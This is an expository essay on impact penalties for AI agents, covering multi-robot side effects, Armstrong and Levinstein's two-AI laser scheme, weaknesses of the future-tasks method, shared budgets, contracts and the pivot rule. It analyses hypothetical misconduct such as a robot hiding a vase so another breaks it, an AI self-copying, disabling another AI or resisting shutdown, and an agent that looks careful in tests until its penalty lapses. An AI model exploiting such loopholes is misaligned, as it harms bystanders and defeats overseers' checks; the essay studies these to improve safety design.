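Researchers tested both main penalties for interference, the incentive that Turner had called clinginess. Krakovna and colleagues used the conveyor belt with the plate of sushi. Turner and colleagues put a person in the path of a moving pallet. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square. If it blocked the pallet on the way, the experimenters deducted 2 from its performance score without showing the agent. The setup represented a factory where robots should not get in the workers' way.

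| Test and deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, relative reachability | took the sushi | left it | left it |
| Sushi, attainable utility | took the sushi | left it | left it |
| Sushi, simple reachability | left it | left it | left it |
| Pallet, attainable utility | blocked the pallet | let it pass | let it pass |

The starting-state baseline otherwise causes interference, but it doesn't in the third row because of how the environment was designed. The simple measure considers only whether the agent can return to the starting state, and in this small world it never can, even if it rescues the sushi. The penalty is therefore at its maximum whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. In her interview on AXRP, Krakovna called this an artifact of the environment and said she would have expected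 the measure to cause interference.

Both experiments are limited tests of Turner's dilemma because the person in them never reacts to the agent. The diner eats the sushi if it arrives, and the person beside the pallet waits. Since the person's actions are the same whether or not the agent acts, all three of Turner's formulas give the same answer. The experiments show that an inaction baseline can protect what other people were going to do anyway, but they provide no evidence about scapegoating or about how an agent treats people who respond to it.

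Krakovna later replaced the example with a definition. On AXRP she explained that a penalty avoids interference if, when the agent has no task, its best policy is the baseline policy, normally to do nothing. Her future-tasks method provably meets this condition when nothing happens by chance, but chance makes it harder to meet. Suppose a person comes in to eat the sushi one time in ten. The agent should leave the plate alone when the person is coming, and should not destroy the sushi when nobody is. An average over the two cases describes neither, so the agent has to be compared with what would have happened in the particular case. A programmer can do this in a simulation by reusing the same random numbers, but Krakovna saw no clear way to do it in the real world. A second robot that chooses at random, as in the corridor, would cause the same difficulty.

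### When the person is a second robot

Koen Holtman, commenting on Vika's work, asked for models with at least two players. He expected power-seeking to become catastrophic mainly when several agents with different goals interact. Turner answered that it should be enough for each AI to avoid gaining much power, though he was also studying cases with many players. Two robots can still have problems even if neither gains power.

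In a constructed example, robot 1 earns a reward of 1 for moving a vase from a table onto a stationary conveyor belt. Robot 2 earns a reward of 1 for starting the belt, which carries a parcel to the door. If the vase is also on the belt, it falls off the end and breaks. Neither action does harm alone, so the breakage is a joint side effect. As in the corridor, the damage has size 1 and each robot's penalty has a weight of 4. For now, the penalty covers only broken vases.

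Suppose first that in each robot's baseline, the other continues its policy, and that robot 2 starts the belt at a fixed time, whatever is on it. If robot 1 had stayed idle, the vase would still be on the table when the belt started. If robot 2 had stayed idle, the vase would be sitting on a motionless belt. Either robot could have saved the vase by staying idle, so each receives the full penalty of 4 and ends up with −3.

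Robot 1 can avoid this by leaving the vase where it is, for a total of 0. If it can unplug the belt for a loss of 0.2, it does better to unplug it and then put the vase down, for a total of 0.8. The vase survives, but the parcel stays where it is. This is clinginess toward a robot instead of a person. Robot 2 has a matching incentive to fence off the belt before robot 1 arrives. A broader penalty would also penalize robot 1 for the undelivered parcel, since the parcel reaches the door in robot 1's baseline. Whether this stops robot 1 from unplugging the belt depends on how heavily the penalty weights a late parcel relative to a broken vase.

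If robot 2 has learned to check the belt, robot 1 doesn't need to unplug it. Once the vase is there, robot 2 gets −3 for starting the belt and 0 for waiting, so it waits. Robot 1 keeps its full reward and gets no penalty for breakage. If robot 2 reaches the belt first, the roles are reversed and it blocks robot 1. If neither robot can see what the other has chosen, their payoffs are the same as those in the corridor table.

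Now suppose the penalty doesn't count the other robot's responses, as in Turner's last formula. When robot 1 puts the vase down, its two simulations leave out anything robot 2 does from then on, so the vase is whole in both and robot 1 gets no penalty. When robot 2 starts the belt, the vase is on it in both simulations, so robot 2 gets the full penalty of 4. Robot 1 no longer has a reason to unplug the belt, but it also has no reason to keep the vase off it.

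With a reward of 1 for the parcel, robot 2 again waits, and the outcome is the same as before. The two rules give different results when the parcel is urgent. Suppose it is worth 5, so that robot 2 starts the belt even if it is penalized for a broken vase. The belt can no longer be unplugged, but robot 1 can put the vase on a shelf for a reward of 0.9.

| Rule | Robot 1 puts the vase | Robot 1 earns | Robot 2 earns | Vase |
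|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other's policy runs on | on the shelf | 0.9 | 5 | whole |
| Responses excused | on the belt | 1 | 1 | broken |

Under the second rule, robot 1 gains a tenth of a point by using the belt, which destroys the vase and reduces robot 2's score by four points. Robot 1 does this because it has no reason to choose the shelf, not because it intends any harm.

The incentive is worse if robot 1's task is to get rid of the vase. Robot 1 would incur the full penalty for smashing it, but no penalty for leaving the work to robot 2. Robot 1 then gains by hiding the vase under a cloth, so that robot 2 starts the belt without noticing it. Robot 2 may also be easier to manipulate than a person, particularly if both robots run the same software and robot 1 can predict robot 2's actions exactly. If robot 2 keeps learning and the parcel is worth 1 again, it will eventually learn from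 the penalties to leave the belt alone. Starting the belt is worth 1 − 4*p* when a proportion *p* of starts break a hidden vase, so once *p* exceeds a quarter, robot 2 gives up and robot 1's scapegoating has turned into blocking.

Timing can also remove the penalty. If the robots act in the same step, robot 1's simulations leave out the start of the belt, and robot 2's leave out the arrival of the vase. Neither robot's simulations contain a breakage, so neither robot is penalized. If the rule included the other robot's move in the same step, both would receive the full penalty. The robots' combined penalty for one broken vase can therefore be 0, 4 or 8.

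The published stepwise penalties are closer to the rule that charges both robots. Their rollouts would include robot 2's response if the simulator contained its policy. But the first robot's share depends on the delay. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later step, so robot 1 pays nothing if the vase breaks after that step. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences at all later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor γ at each one. For a vase that breaks *k* steps after robot 1 puts it down, and stays broken, the penalty becomes

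$$4\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{j=k}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,j} = 4\gamma^{k}$$

With γ = 0.99, a delay of 100 steps reduces the penalty from 4 to about 1.5. If the delay is 138 steps or more, the penalty is smaller than the reward of 1 that robot 1 gets for putting the vase on the belt. So if the belt runs only at long intervals, robot 1 can avoid most of the penalty by putting the vase down just after the belt stops.

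## Two AIs aiming one laser: small impacts that add up

When the two robots moved in the same step and each robot's penalty left out the other's move, the vase broke and neither robot was penalized for it. In 2015, Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed using the same gap on purpose. A strong impact penalty keeps an AI from causing large harms, but also from providing large benefits. They wanted to obtain one chosen benefit while the penalty still ruled out everything else.

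Armstrong and Levinstein's example is an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that can deflect it if someone supplies the coordinates. A single low-impact AI would not supply them, because a saved planet differs enormously from the baseline, in which nobody turned the AI on and the asteroid hit. The designer could reduce the weight of the impact penalty until the AI cooperates, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn against this because a million small reductions might change nothing, and the next might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

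Instead, one AI, Alice, supplies the x-coordinate, and another, Bob, supplies the y-coordinate. Each AI's reward depends only on what happens if the other is switched off.

### Why the laser hits

Let *p* be the probability that Bob is off. Alice picks the action *a* with the highest value of

$$p\,\big[u(a) - \mu R(a)\big] + (1-p)\,c$$

Here *u* is the task reward, 1 for the correct x-coordinate and 0 otherwise, and *R* is the impact. Both refer to a world in which Bob is off. If Bob is on, Alice gets the constant *c* whatever it does, so *c* doesn't affect Alice's choice.

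With Bob off, nobody supplies a correct y-coordinate, so the laser misses whichever x-coordinate Alice gives. The correct x-coordinate therefore has no impact and earns 1, while a wrong one earns 0. Alice could also give the correct coordinate and secretly copy itself onto other computers, but that would change the world even with Bob off, and a penalty of 10 would bring the total to −9. For *p* = 0.001, the three options are worth 0.001, 0 and −0.009, leaving out *c*. Alice gives the correct coordinate and does nothing else, although it is 99.9 per cent certain that Bob is on. Bob does the same with the y-coordinate, and the laser deflects the asteroid.

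Given Bob's answer, the laser would miss without Alice's, so the marginal effect of Alice's answer is the whole deflection. But Alice's penalty compares a world with Alice to one without, assuming Bob is off in both, and the laser misses either way. Each AI therefore has a low impact when the other is off, even though together they save the planet.

Neither AI has to hold a false belief. As Armstrong explained in *Utility vs Probability*, an AI weighs what it could gain in each possible world by the probability of that world, so doubling its rewards in one world has the same effect on its choices as doubling the odds of that world. Multiplying those rewards by zero makes the AI act as if the world were impossible, without believing that it is. But this assumes that the AI cannot influence which world comes about. If Alice could switch Bob off, a low value of *c* would give Alice a reason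 to do so, and a high value would give Alice a reason to keep Bob running. The designer can try to balance these incentives, but this requires access to Alice's probability estimates, and news that arrives beforehand can upset the balance.

Readers of Armstrong's original post, *High impact from low impact*, found other weak points. One noted that the correct y-coordinate might reach the laser by another route. Even a tiny chance of this could matter, because Armstrong and Levinstein cap the task reward but not the penalty. If the chance is one in a million and the penalty for saving the planet is more than a million, Alice does better by giving a wrong answer.

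Another reader pointed out that Alice would ignore harm due after the asteroid's impact, because the only world that counts for Alice is the one where the asteroid hits. Alice could therefore run a Ponzi scheme to pay for more hardware, as long as no investor would ask for money back before the impact. In the real world the asteroid misses, and the investors lose their savings.

A third asked why the scheme needs two AIs if a designer can make one act on a false assumption. Armstrong answered that "deflect the meteor but without having undue impact" is hard to define. Reduced impact and a false assumption are each easier to define, and the scheme combines them. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), doubted that even "the correct x-coordinate" is a safe request, because an AI that has to work out the physics itself might find an unintended way to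 influence the world. Given a complete mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, Kosoy argued, a program that only solves mathematical problems would be enough.

### When the AIs can see each other

The scheme breaks down if Alice and Bob control robots that have to move around and aim the laser by hand, because Alice's robot soon meets Bob's. Alice's reward still depends only on worlds in which Bob is off, and the only such worlds that now fit the evidence are ones in which the camera is faulty or somebody has built a decoy. The best action in those worlds may be to repair the camera. If the evidence rules those worlds out too, every action is worth the same, so the reward no longer determines what Alice does. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that the robots' behaviour is likely to become undefined.

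Making the AI disbelieve its evidence is no better, because its behaviour, even if good, would suit a world that does not exist. In *The president didn't die*, Armstrong imagined an AI that must assume the US president has died, whatever it observes. It has to suppose that a conspiracy is hiding the death, and each time it fails to uncover the conspiracy, it has to suppose a larger one.

Robots also create a loophole even if they never meet. Alice could build a robot that aims correctly if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on, and Alice's reward doesn't constrain what that something else is. Armstrong identified this flaw in *High impact from low impact continued* and suggested also requiring that a superintelligent observer reading Alice's output be unable to deduce that Bob's status matters.

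Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that an AI could instead learn general concepts that apply when the other AI is off, such as "don't take over the world", and carry them over to when it is on. Their counterexample is the concept "if the other AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts". This concept fits every low-impact outcome with the other AI off, so the AI can't tell it apart from the intended concept using only experience of that case.

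The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue. People find "grue" artificial, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes all such concepts.

A dangerous rule can also look ordinary. In another of Armstrong's examples, the vice president would start a nuclear war on taking office, and a well-behaved AI would launch a coup to prevent it. If the president dies on 1 April, "launch a coup if the vice president takes over" and "launch a coup on 2 April" have the same result. If the president lives, an AI following the second rule overthrows a government for no reason.

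Armstrong's most detailed repair, in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, allows the robot's goals to refer only to facts whose probability changes by less than a factor of 100 when the other AI is switched on. Meeting the other robot is almost impossible if the other AI is off, so the robot's goals cannot refer to such a meeting. A laser that cuts the chance of an asteroid impact tenfold stays within the limit. But so does a fiftyfold rise in the chance of nuclear war, a problem raised in the discussion under the post, and Armstrong wrote that he was not sure the idea was sound. He kept working on the general problem, which he later called concept extrapolation, and discussed it in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

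### A hundred shifts of one per cent

Two AIs that can save a planet without incurring a penalty could also wreck something without a penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein list this among the known issues with their approach, noting that a series of low-impact AIs may have a large impact through their separate decisions, even if no single AI does.

Suppose 100 purchasing agents trade copper, and each may move the price by at most 1 per cent from its baseline. If each raises the price by 1 per cent of its original level, the price doubles, even though every agent has kept to its limit. If each instead measures its 1 per cent from the price the previous agent left, the price rises by about 170 per cent, since 1.01¹⁰⁰ is about 2.70. The same arithmetic applies to fishers who share a lake.

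The shifts might cancel out instead. Say each agent moves the price up or down by 1 per cent with equal probability, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' moves. The standard deviation of the total, in percentage points, is

$$\sqrt{100\,(1 + 99\rho)}$$

This is 10 if the agents act independently, 33 if the correlation is only 0.1, and 100 if they all move together. Smaller limits don't solve the problem. With 10,000 agents limited to 0.01 per cent each, the figure for independent agents falls from 10 to 1, but with a correlation of 0.1 it only falls from 33 to 32.

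Copies of the same software that read the same news are unlikely to act independently. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a general version of the result: the risk from a shock common to all agents does not average out, however many agents there are. Some of this risk remains even when the agents all run different models and suffer independent shocks, provided that they respond to one another and the strength of their response varies with the environment.

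Joint side effects, such as the table that collapses under two boxes, have no separate impacts to add up. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The proof needs only three capabilities, two of which jointly produce the third. In the laser example, the two coordinates play the role of the first two capabilities. A diagram of links between pairs of capabilities cannot represent the danger, because neither of the two leads to the third by itself. Testing each agent separately, however carefully, therefore cannot guarantee that the group is safe.

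### Indifference as a patch

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. This helps with one version of the problem, in which an AI plans around the others, for instance by leaving half of a harmful job for another AI to finish. An AI that gains nothing from what the others do has no reason to plan this way.

But even when agents are indifferent to each other, their impacts can add up without anyone planning it. Each copper trader would calculate its impact as if the other 99 were absent, find a shift of 1 per cent, and go ahead. Indifference can even remove a safeguard, because a trader that took the others into account might notice that its own purchase would set off a panic, and hold back. The laser shows most clearly that indifference does not limit joint impact, since Alice and Bob have a huge impact together precisely because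 each is indifferent to worlds in which the other is on.

The patch also has the scheme's other weaknesses, because it uses the same method of adjusting rewards. It becomes unreliable when the AIs can observe or influence one another, as most agents that share a world can. Armstrong and Levinstein call it a patch for one issue and say that a proof that no others exist would be very useful. They note that without such a proof, designers stop patching when they can't think of any more objections, which may be before the design is safe.

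### One budget for everyone

The direct remedy is to limit the total. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) sets out a common form of this, in which the cost at each step depends on the state and on all the agents' actions together, and the team has to keep the sum within a budget *d* for each episode:

$$\sum_t c(s_t, a_{1,t}, \ldots, a_{n,t}) \le d$$

Because the cost function takes all the actions at once, it can register joint side effects.

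*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) applies the idea to software agents that order supplies. Each of fifty agents may place orders of up to $50,000, while the company tolerates $250,000 of unhedged exposure in a trading day. One maximum order from each agent would total $2.5 million. A trusted program calculates the loss each order could leave behind, charges it to a shared ledger, and refuses any order that would take the total over the limit. Checks on individual orders let the agents overshoot the limit 2.4 times, whereas the ledger kept them within it. The agents do not report their own charges, because a compromised tool could split one large order into many small ones or misstate what kind of order it is.

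However, a shared budget can let some agents block others. If the copper traders may move the price by 5 per cent in total, the first five to use their full 1 per cent leave nothing for the other 95. Equal shares of 0.05 per cent avoid this but waste whatever an agent does not need. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and Li, 2026) describes a system that learns the shares. It enforces the budget with a single penalty rate on the agents' combined use, and each agent bears a learned fraction of the penalty, chosen to maximise the agents' total reward. In four simulated settings with 3 to 400 agents, this raised average welfare by up to 29 per cent compared with penalising every agent equally or setting a separate penalty rate for each. The agents stayed within budget in the electricity-grid and driving simulations. In the inventory simulation, the method only reduced violations, whereas the ledger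 refuses them outright.

### Promises that other agents can rely on

Agents can also divide a limit into shares and each promise to stay within one. If each copper trader promises to move the price by no more than 0.05 per cent of its original level, each can assume that the others will do the same, and the total change cannot exceed 5 per cent. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this idea to build shields, filters that block an agent's unsafe actions before it takes them.

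In their simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns most from (1, 0). A shield that has to allow for anything the other agent might do never permits a 1, so both agents must choose 0. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1. In the corridor, one robot would promise to wait and the other would go.

A contract contains one promise φᵢ for each agent, and the promises together must imply the safety rule Φ for the whole team:

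$$\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge \varphi_n \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi$$

Each agent may assume that all the others keep their promises, so A's shield relies on B's promise and B's shield on A's. Adalat and colleagues avoid circular reasoning by checking the whole contract at once. A program starts with every possible situation and removes those in which an agent has already broken its promise. It then repeatedly removes any situation in which it cannot give each agent a list of permitted actions such that every combination leads to a remaining situation. When it can remove no more, the contract passes if the starting situation remains, and the lists become the agents' shields.

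Adalat and colleagues proved that a team whose members choose only from their lists never breaks the safety rule. The agents need not communicate while they act, as long as each can work out its own list from what it observes. They also proved that the team can achieve the best safe behaviour if the library of approved contracts includes one that permits it. During training, a selection program tries out the approved contracts and favours those that have recently earned the most reward. Switching contracts between episodes is provably safe, but there is no proof that the program settles on the best one.

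The method was tested in six simulated environments, with three training runs for each setting. In one environment, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal, and the runner must always have a way back until it gets there. An ordinary shield has to allow for an agent stepping off its plate, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. Under the contract, the two agents promise to stay on their plates until the runner arrives, so the runner can go through. In three of the six environments, including a warehouse, no set of separate shields could enforce the team's rule without contracts. Where ordinary shields did work, agents with contracts earned more reward and came close to the results of a single controller directing all the agents.

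The described test settings have only two or three learning agents, far fewer than 100 traders. The method needs a finite model of the environment and searches for contracts before training. For two cars following a third, the program approved 22 of 12,001 candidates. The number of possible contracts also grows very quickly with team size. With ten candidate promises per agent, there are 100 contracts for two agents and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred.

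Contracts remove the main weakness of the laser scheme, because an agent that relies on another's promise does not have to act as if the other were absent. Alice and Bob could therefore watch each other freely. But somebody would have to write the rule that their promises together implement, and Armstrong devised the laser scheme to avoid defining which impacts are acceptable. The supply ledger has a similar limitation, since its operator has to decide beforehand how much to charge for each kind of effect.

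## A second AI that changes the baseline

In the laser scheme, each AI's reward depended on a world in which the other AI was off. In the future-tasks method, which Krakovna and colleagues published in 2020, an agent's reward depends instead on a simulated world in which the agent itself does nothing and everyone else carries on. If another agent wrecks that simulated world, the first agent's reward no longer discourages it from wrecking the real one.

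### Keeping later tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, an agent that has broken a vase cannot later put flowers in it. They therefore give the agent an auxiliary reward, on top of its task reward, for the later tasks it could still carry out. The designer does not have to list these tasks, because reaching each possible state of the environment counts as one.

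In the basic version, the auxiliary reward in state *s* is

$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

*Nᵢ*(*s*) is the fewest steps the agent needs to reach the goal of task *i*. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so a slow task counts for less than a quick one, and an impossible task counts for nothing. *F*(*i*), the probability of task *i*, is the same for every task. *D*(*s*) is 1 if the current task is over and otherwise 1 − γ, which represents the chance that the task ends at any given step. The weight β sets how much later tasks matter. Krakovna and colleagues use the highest β at which the agent still completes its current task.

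This version makes the agent interfere with others. In a world with only two states, sushi on the plate and sushi eaten, doing nothing lets a diner eat the sushi, which is irreversible. If the agent holds the plate back, it can still reach either state. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, holding the plate back earns 0.985 in total after the first step, and letting the diner eat earns 0.495.

To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues added a comparison with a reference agent, a simulated copy that has done nothing since the beginning. Both agents attempt the same later task, one from the real state *s* and the other from the state *s′* of the idle world. Whichever finishes first has to wait for the other. The auxiliary reward becomes

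$$r_{aux}(s, s') = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\big]$$

Suppose a task takes five steps from the idle world. If it takes three steps from the actual world, the agent still earns only γ⁵, so it gains nothing by improving on the idle world. If it takes eight, the agent earns γ⁸, which is slightly less. The agent earns nothing for a task that the reference agent cannot do. In the sushi example, the agent now earns 0.490 for holding the plate back, slightly less than the 0.495 it earns for letting the diner eat.

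The larger of the two step counts is always at least the reference agent's own, so the method avoids interference in a deterministic world. It also gives the agent the same incentives there as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

In simulations, the comparison stopped the agent from taking the sushi and did not increase side effects elsewhere. In a puzzle with three boxes, an agent that estimated the auxiliary reward with a neural network caused about one side effect per episode, with or without the comparison, while an agent with no auxiliary reward caused three. However, nothing in these small worlds could make most of the agent's possible future tasks impossible.

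### How a second AI could cancel the reward

*Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* (Schimpf and Fluri, 2022) describes a world that does contain such a threat. At the start, the AI with the auxiliary reward, A, is the only advanced AI. Its designer added the auxiliary reward because A's task reward is unsafe. Unless A prevents it, somebody will soon build another AI, B, which will take the Earth apart for its own purposes. A's baseline policy is to do nothing, which would not stop B.

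The argument then has four steps:

1. Whatever A does in reality, the method keeps simulating the world in which A has been idle since the start.
2. At some point B appears in that simulation, even if A has already prevented B in reality.
3. B destroys the simulated Earth, and the reference agent can no longer reach any reasonable goal.
4. A earns auxiliary reward only for goals that the reference agent can reach too, so the auxiliary reward falls to zero. Only the unsafe task reward is left.

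A version of the formula in Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, makes the last step easier to see. They split each term into two factors:

$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))} = \gamma^{N_i(s')} \cdot \gamma^{\max(N_i(s)-N_i(s'),\,0)}$$

The first factor depends only on the idle world and acts as a weight on the task. Once B has made the task unachievable in the idle world, the weight is zero, and nothing A does to the task in reality affects A's reward.

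To see the size of the effect, suppose there are ten equally likely later tasks, each of which A could carry out at once, and β is 10. Keeping a task permanently achievable is worth 1 in total, as long as the reference agent could do it too. A's unsafe task reward gives A 0.4 for each task it ruins, for example by melting down the equipment for spare parts. A has already stopped B, so all ten tasks are achievable in reality.

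| Tasks achievable in the idle world | A's total if it ruins nothing | A's total if it ruins all ten | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | ruin nothing |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | ruin nine, for 4.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | ruin all ten |

When B removes nine of the ten tasks from the idle world, A still protects the tenth but has no reason to spare the other nine. A stops protecting each task that B removes, so B can make A dangerous without destroying everything, and people who have just escaped B then lose nearly as much to A.

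### Testing the argument

Schimpf and Fluri call the argument a hypothesis and report no experiments. It mostly agrees with the formula, but the auxiliary reward does not always fall exactly to zero. Every possible state counts as a task, including the wrecked Earth, and the reference agent can reach that state because it is already there. The remaining reward is for being able to reach the wrecked Earth, and A can earn the most of it by letting B go ahead. This may not matter in practice, since the agents in the experiments drew their tasks from states they had already encountered. An AI that had never seen a wrecked Earth would have no such task, so its auxiliary reward would be zero.

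The argument also assumes that the simulation predicts B. In the same post, Schimpf and Fluri object that a simulation running from the start accumulates too much uncertainty to compute the auxiliary reward properly. The argument and the objection can both be right, because an uncertain forecast weakens the protection without removing it. If B destroys the idle world with probability *p*, keeping a task is worth 1 − *p*, and A starts ruining tasks once *p* is above 0.6.

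The auxiliary reward works normally until B strikes in the simulation. If A can choose when to act, it does best to wait for that step, when ruining a task no longer carries a penalty. A would therefore look careful in tests run before then.

An asteroid would leave the idle world just as empty as a destructive AI would, and so would several agents fishing a lake until nothing is left. But another AI, unlike an asteroid, can create a circular problem. Suppose A and B both have unsafe task rewards and both use the future-tasks method. If A's simulation shows B ruining everything while A is idle, A's auxiliary reward disappears and A starts ruining things too. B's simulation then correctly shows A doing so, and B loses its auxiliary reward as well. If each simulation shows the other AI being careful, both have a reason to be careful. Either pattern can sustain itself, much like the two ways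 of taking turns in the corridor, and the method does not determine which one occurs.

### Restarting the baseline

The argument depends on a baseline that runs from the beginning, which Krakovna and colleagues recommend because of the example of the open front door. A stepwise baseline avoids the problem because, once A has stopped B for good, the baseline restarts from a world without B, and all ten tasks count again.

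However, the stepwise baseline can penalize A for stopping B. Suppose A uses attainable utility preservation, with the ten tasks as its auxiliary goals, each worth 1, and has reached the last step at which it can stop B. All ten goals remain attainable if A stops B, but only one does if A stays idle, a difference of 9. The formula divides this difference by the total attainable after staying idle, which is 1, so the penalty is 9μ. If B would remove all ten goals, the formula divides by zero and the penalty is undefined.

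This happens because attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this research from DeepMind's safety blog, treats whether to penalize gains as a separate choice for the designer. Relative reachability would not penalize A for the tasks it saves. Combining the absolute measure with a baseline from the beginning would be worse, because the rescued world would count as a deviation for as long as it lasted. A could then reduce the penalty by wrecking it, like the robot that catches the vase and then drops it.

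Preventing B may also destroy something, as in Schimpf and Fluri's example of an AI that melts all the world's graphics processors so that nobody can build a rival. Under the future-tasks method, this loss counts only until B destroys the processors in the simulation as well. If one of the ten tasks needs processors and B would destroy them *k* steps later, melting them lowers A's reward by 1 − γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, that is about 0.10 for 10 steps and 0.63 for 100, so A loses less by intervening at the last minute than by intervening early.

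On AXRP, Krakovna raised the possibility of restarting the baseline whenever the agent completes a subtask, though she called this ad hoc. Restarting it would bring all ten tasks back after a rescue, if the designer had thought to make the rescue a subtask.

### Good and bad large interventions

Schimpf and Fluri also argue more generally that an aligned AI, one whose goals match what people want, might have to take drastic steps that nobody foresaw, such as stopping a dangerous rival. They argue that relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks method cannot distinguish such steps from harmful ones, such as preventing people from switching the AI off, and so discourage every large intervention that the task reward does not explicitly encourage. No designer, they add, can list all the good interventions in advance. They grant that relative reachability would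 allow some good interventions under certain baselines, but it would then allow bad ones too.

Other work supports the point about telling good effects from bad. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. The AI would prefer a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight does not help, because mass is the wrong thing to measure. If the AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too. Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure independent of human values probably cannot be useful. For instance, knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool may be harmless, unless somebody needed that particular water.

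Naiff and Goel point out that people agree more readily about the size of an impact than about its value. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would both have recognized the invasion of Poland as a large impact. An impact penalty based on size can rely on that agreement, but exempting good large interventions would require designers to make the value judgements they hoped to avoid. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise that would rule out actions with a large impact and a small or doubtful benefit, such as restraining somebody who the AI thinks might commit a crime.

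Schimpf and Fluri's two arguments also concern different AIs. The broader argument is about an AI with good goals, which might be trusted with a drastic step but has less need of a penalty. In the argument about B, A's task reward is unsafe, so A should not decide for itself which drastic steps are justified. Schimpf and Fluri acknowledge that their case for large interventions depends on whether people expect an aligned AI to guard humanity against other AIs, and they mention a ban on further AI research as an alternative.

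In the comments on the post, one reader asked whether the penalty could start strong and weaken as the AI learns. The reply called a restrictive start sensible and suggested that people could also approve large interventions individually. Such approval would work only if they understood the consequences of both the intervention and doing nothing.

Another reader proposed that the AI stop and report to a supervisor whenever its task seems to require a large intervention, so that the supervisor could add permission to the task. The objection was that almost every decision rules something out, so the supervisor would have to make nearly all of them. The reader then suggested that the AI could learn to predict the supervisor's answers and go ahead when it was confident enough. But a confidence threshold is hard to set, because confidence depends on how many options there are. An AI with twenty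 equally good plans might give each a probability of 5 per cent, even if it were certain that the supervisor would accept any of them.

Lindner and colleagues suggested using a high penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback. This would not reveal the problem with B, because A's auxiliary reward falls to zero whether or not A does any harm. A designer could instead monitor how many tasks the reference agent can still do, which the method has to estimate anyway, and have A stop and ask when that number drops sharply.

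## Charging each agent for its effect on the others

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward for changing the world, whether or not the change makes anyone worse off. An older alternative from economics charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others.

Suppose two robots want the same charging dock, which has room for one. Robot 1 values the dock at 5 and robot 2 at 3. Each reports its value to a program, which gives the dock to the robot with the higher report and makes that robot pay the amount the other loses. Without robot 1, robot 2 would have had the dock and gained 3, so robot 1 pays 3 and keeps a profit of 2. Robot 2 pays nothing, because robot 1 gets the dock whether or not robot 2 is there.

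### The pivot rule

Economists call this the pivot rule, since an agent pays only if its presence changes what the others get. William Vickrey introduced the idea for auctions in 1961, and Clarke (1971) and Groves (1973) developed it for public goods. In general, agent *i* pays

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*)$$

Here *v̂ⱼ*(*x*) is the value agent *j* reports for outcome *x*, and *x\** is the outcome with the highest total reported value, which the program selects. The first sum is the highest total value the others could have had without agent *i*, and the second is the total they get under *x\**.

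Under this rule no agent can gain by misreporting. Robot 1 wins the dock and pays 3 if it reports anything above 3, and loses the dock if it reports less. If robot 2 reports 6, it wins the dock but pays 5 for something worth 3 to it. In general, agent *i*'s payoff after paying is its true value for the chosen outcome, plus the others' reported values for that outcome, minus a term that *i*'s report can't affect. Agent *i* therefore does best when the program maximizes the sum of *i*'s true value and the others' reported values, which the program does if *i* reports honestly.

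In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom set out this proof and explain why the general version of the rule was so rarely used. In their main example, a government sells two radio licences. One bidder wants both or neither and would pay $2 billion for the pair. Two smaller bidders would each pay $2 billion for a single licence, so they win one each. Neither pays anything, because the other bidders would get $2 billion of value whether or not it took part. Together the two winners displace a bidder who would have paid $2 billion, but the rule charges each only for its own marginal effect.

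This makes collusion profitable. If the small bidders value a licence at only $0.5 billion each, they should lose, but if both bid $2 billion, they win and still pay nothing. A single bidder can do the same by registering under two names, which would presumably be easy for software agents. The rule can also discourage useful mergers, since the two small bidders would have to pay $2 billion if they bid as one company. Ausubel and Milgrom show that these problems disappear when every bidder regards the items as substitutes.

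Computation is another obstacle, because the program has to find the best outcome for everyone. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) points out that this is infeasible in complex problems. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* argues that there is little practical value in trying to keep the incentive for honesty while compromising on the mechanism's other properties.

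### Difference rewards

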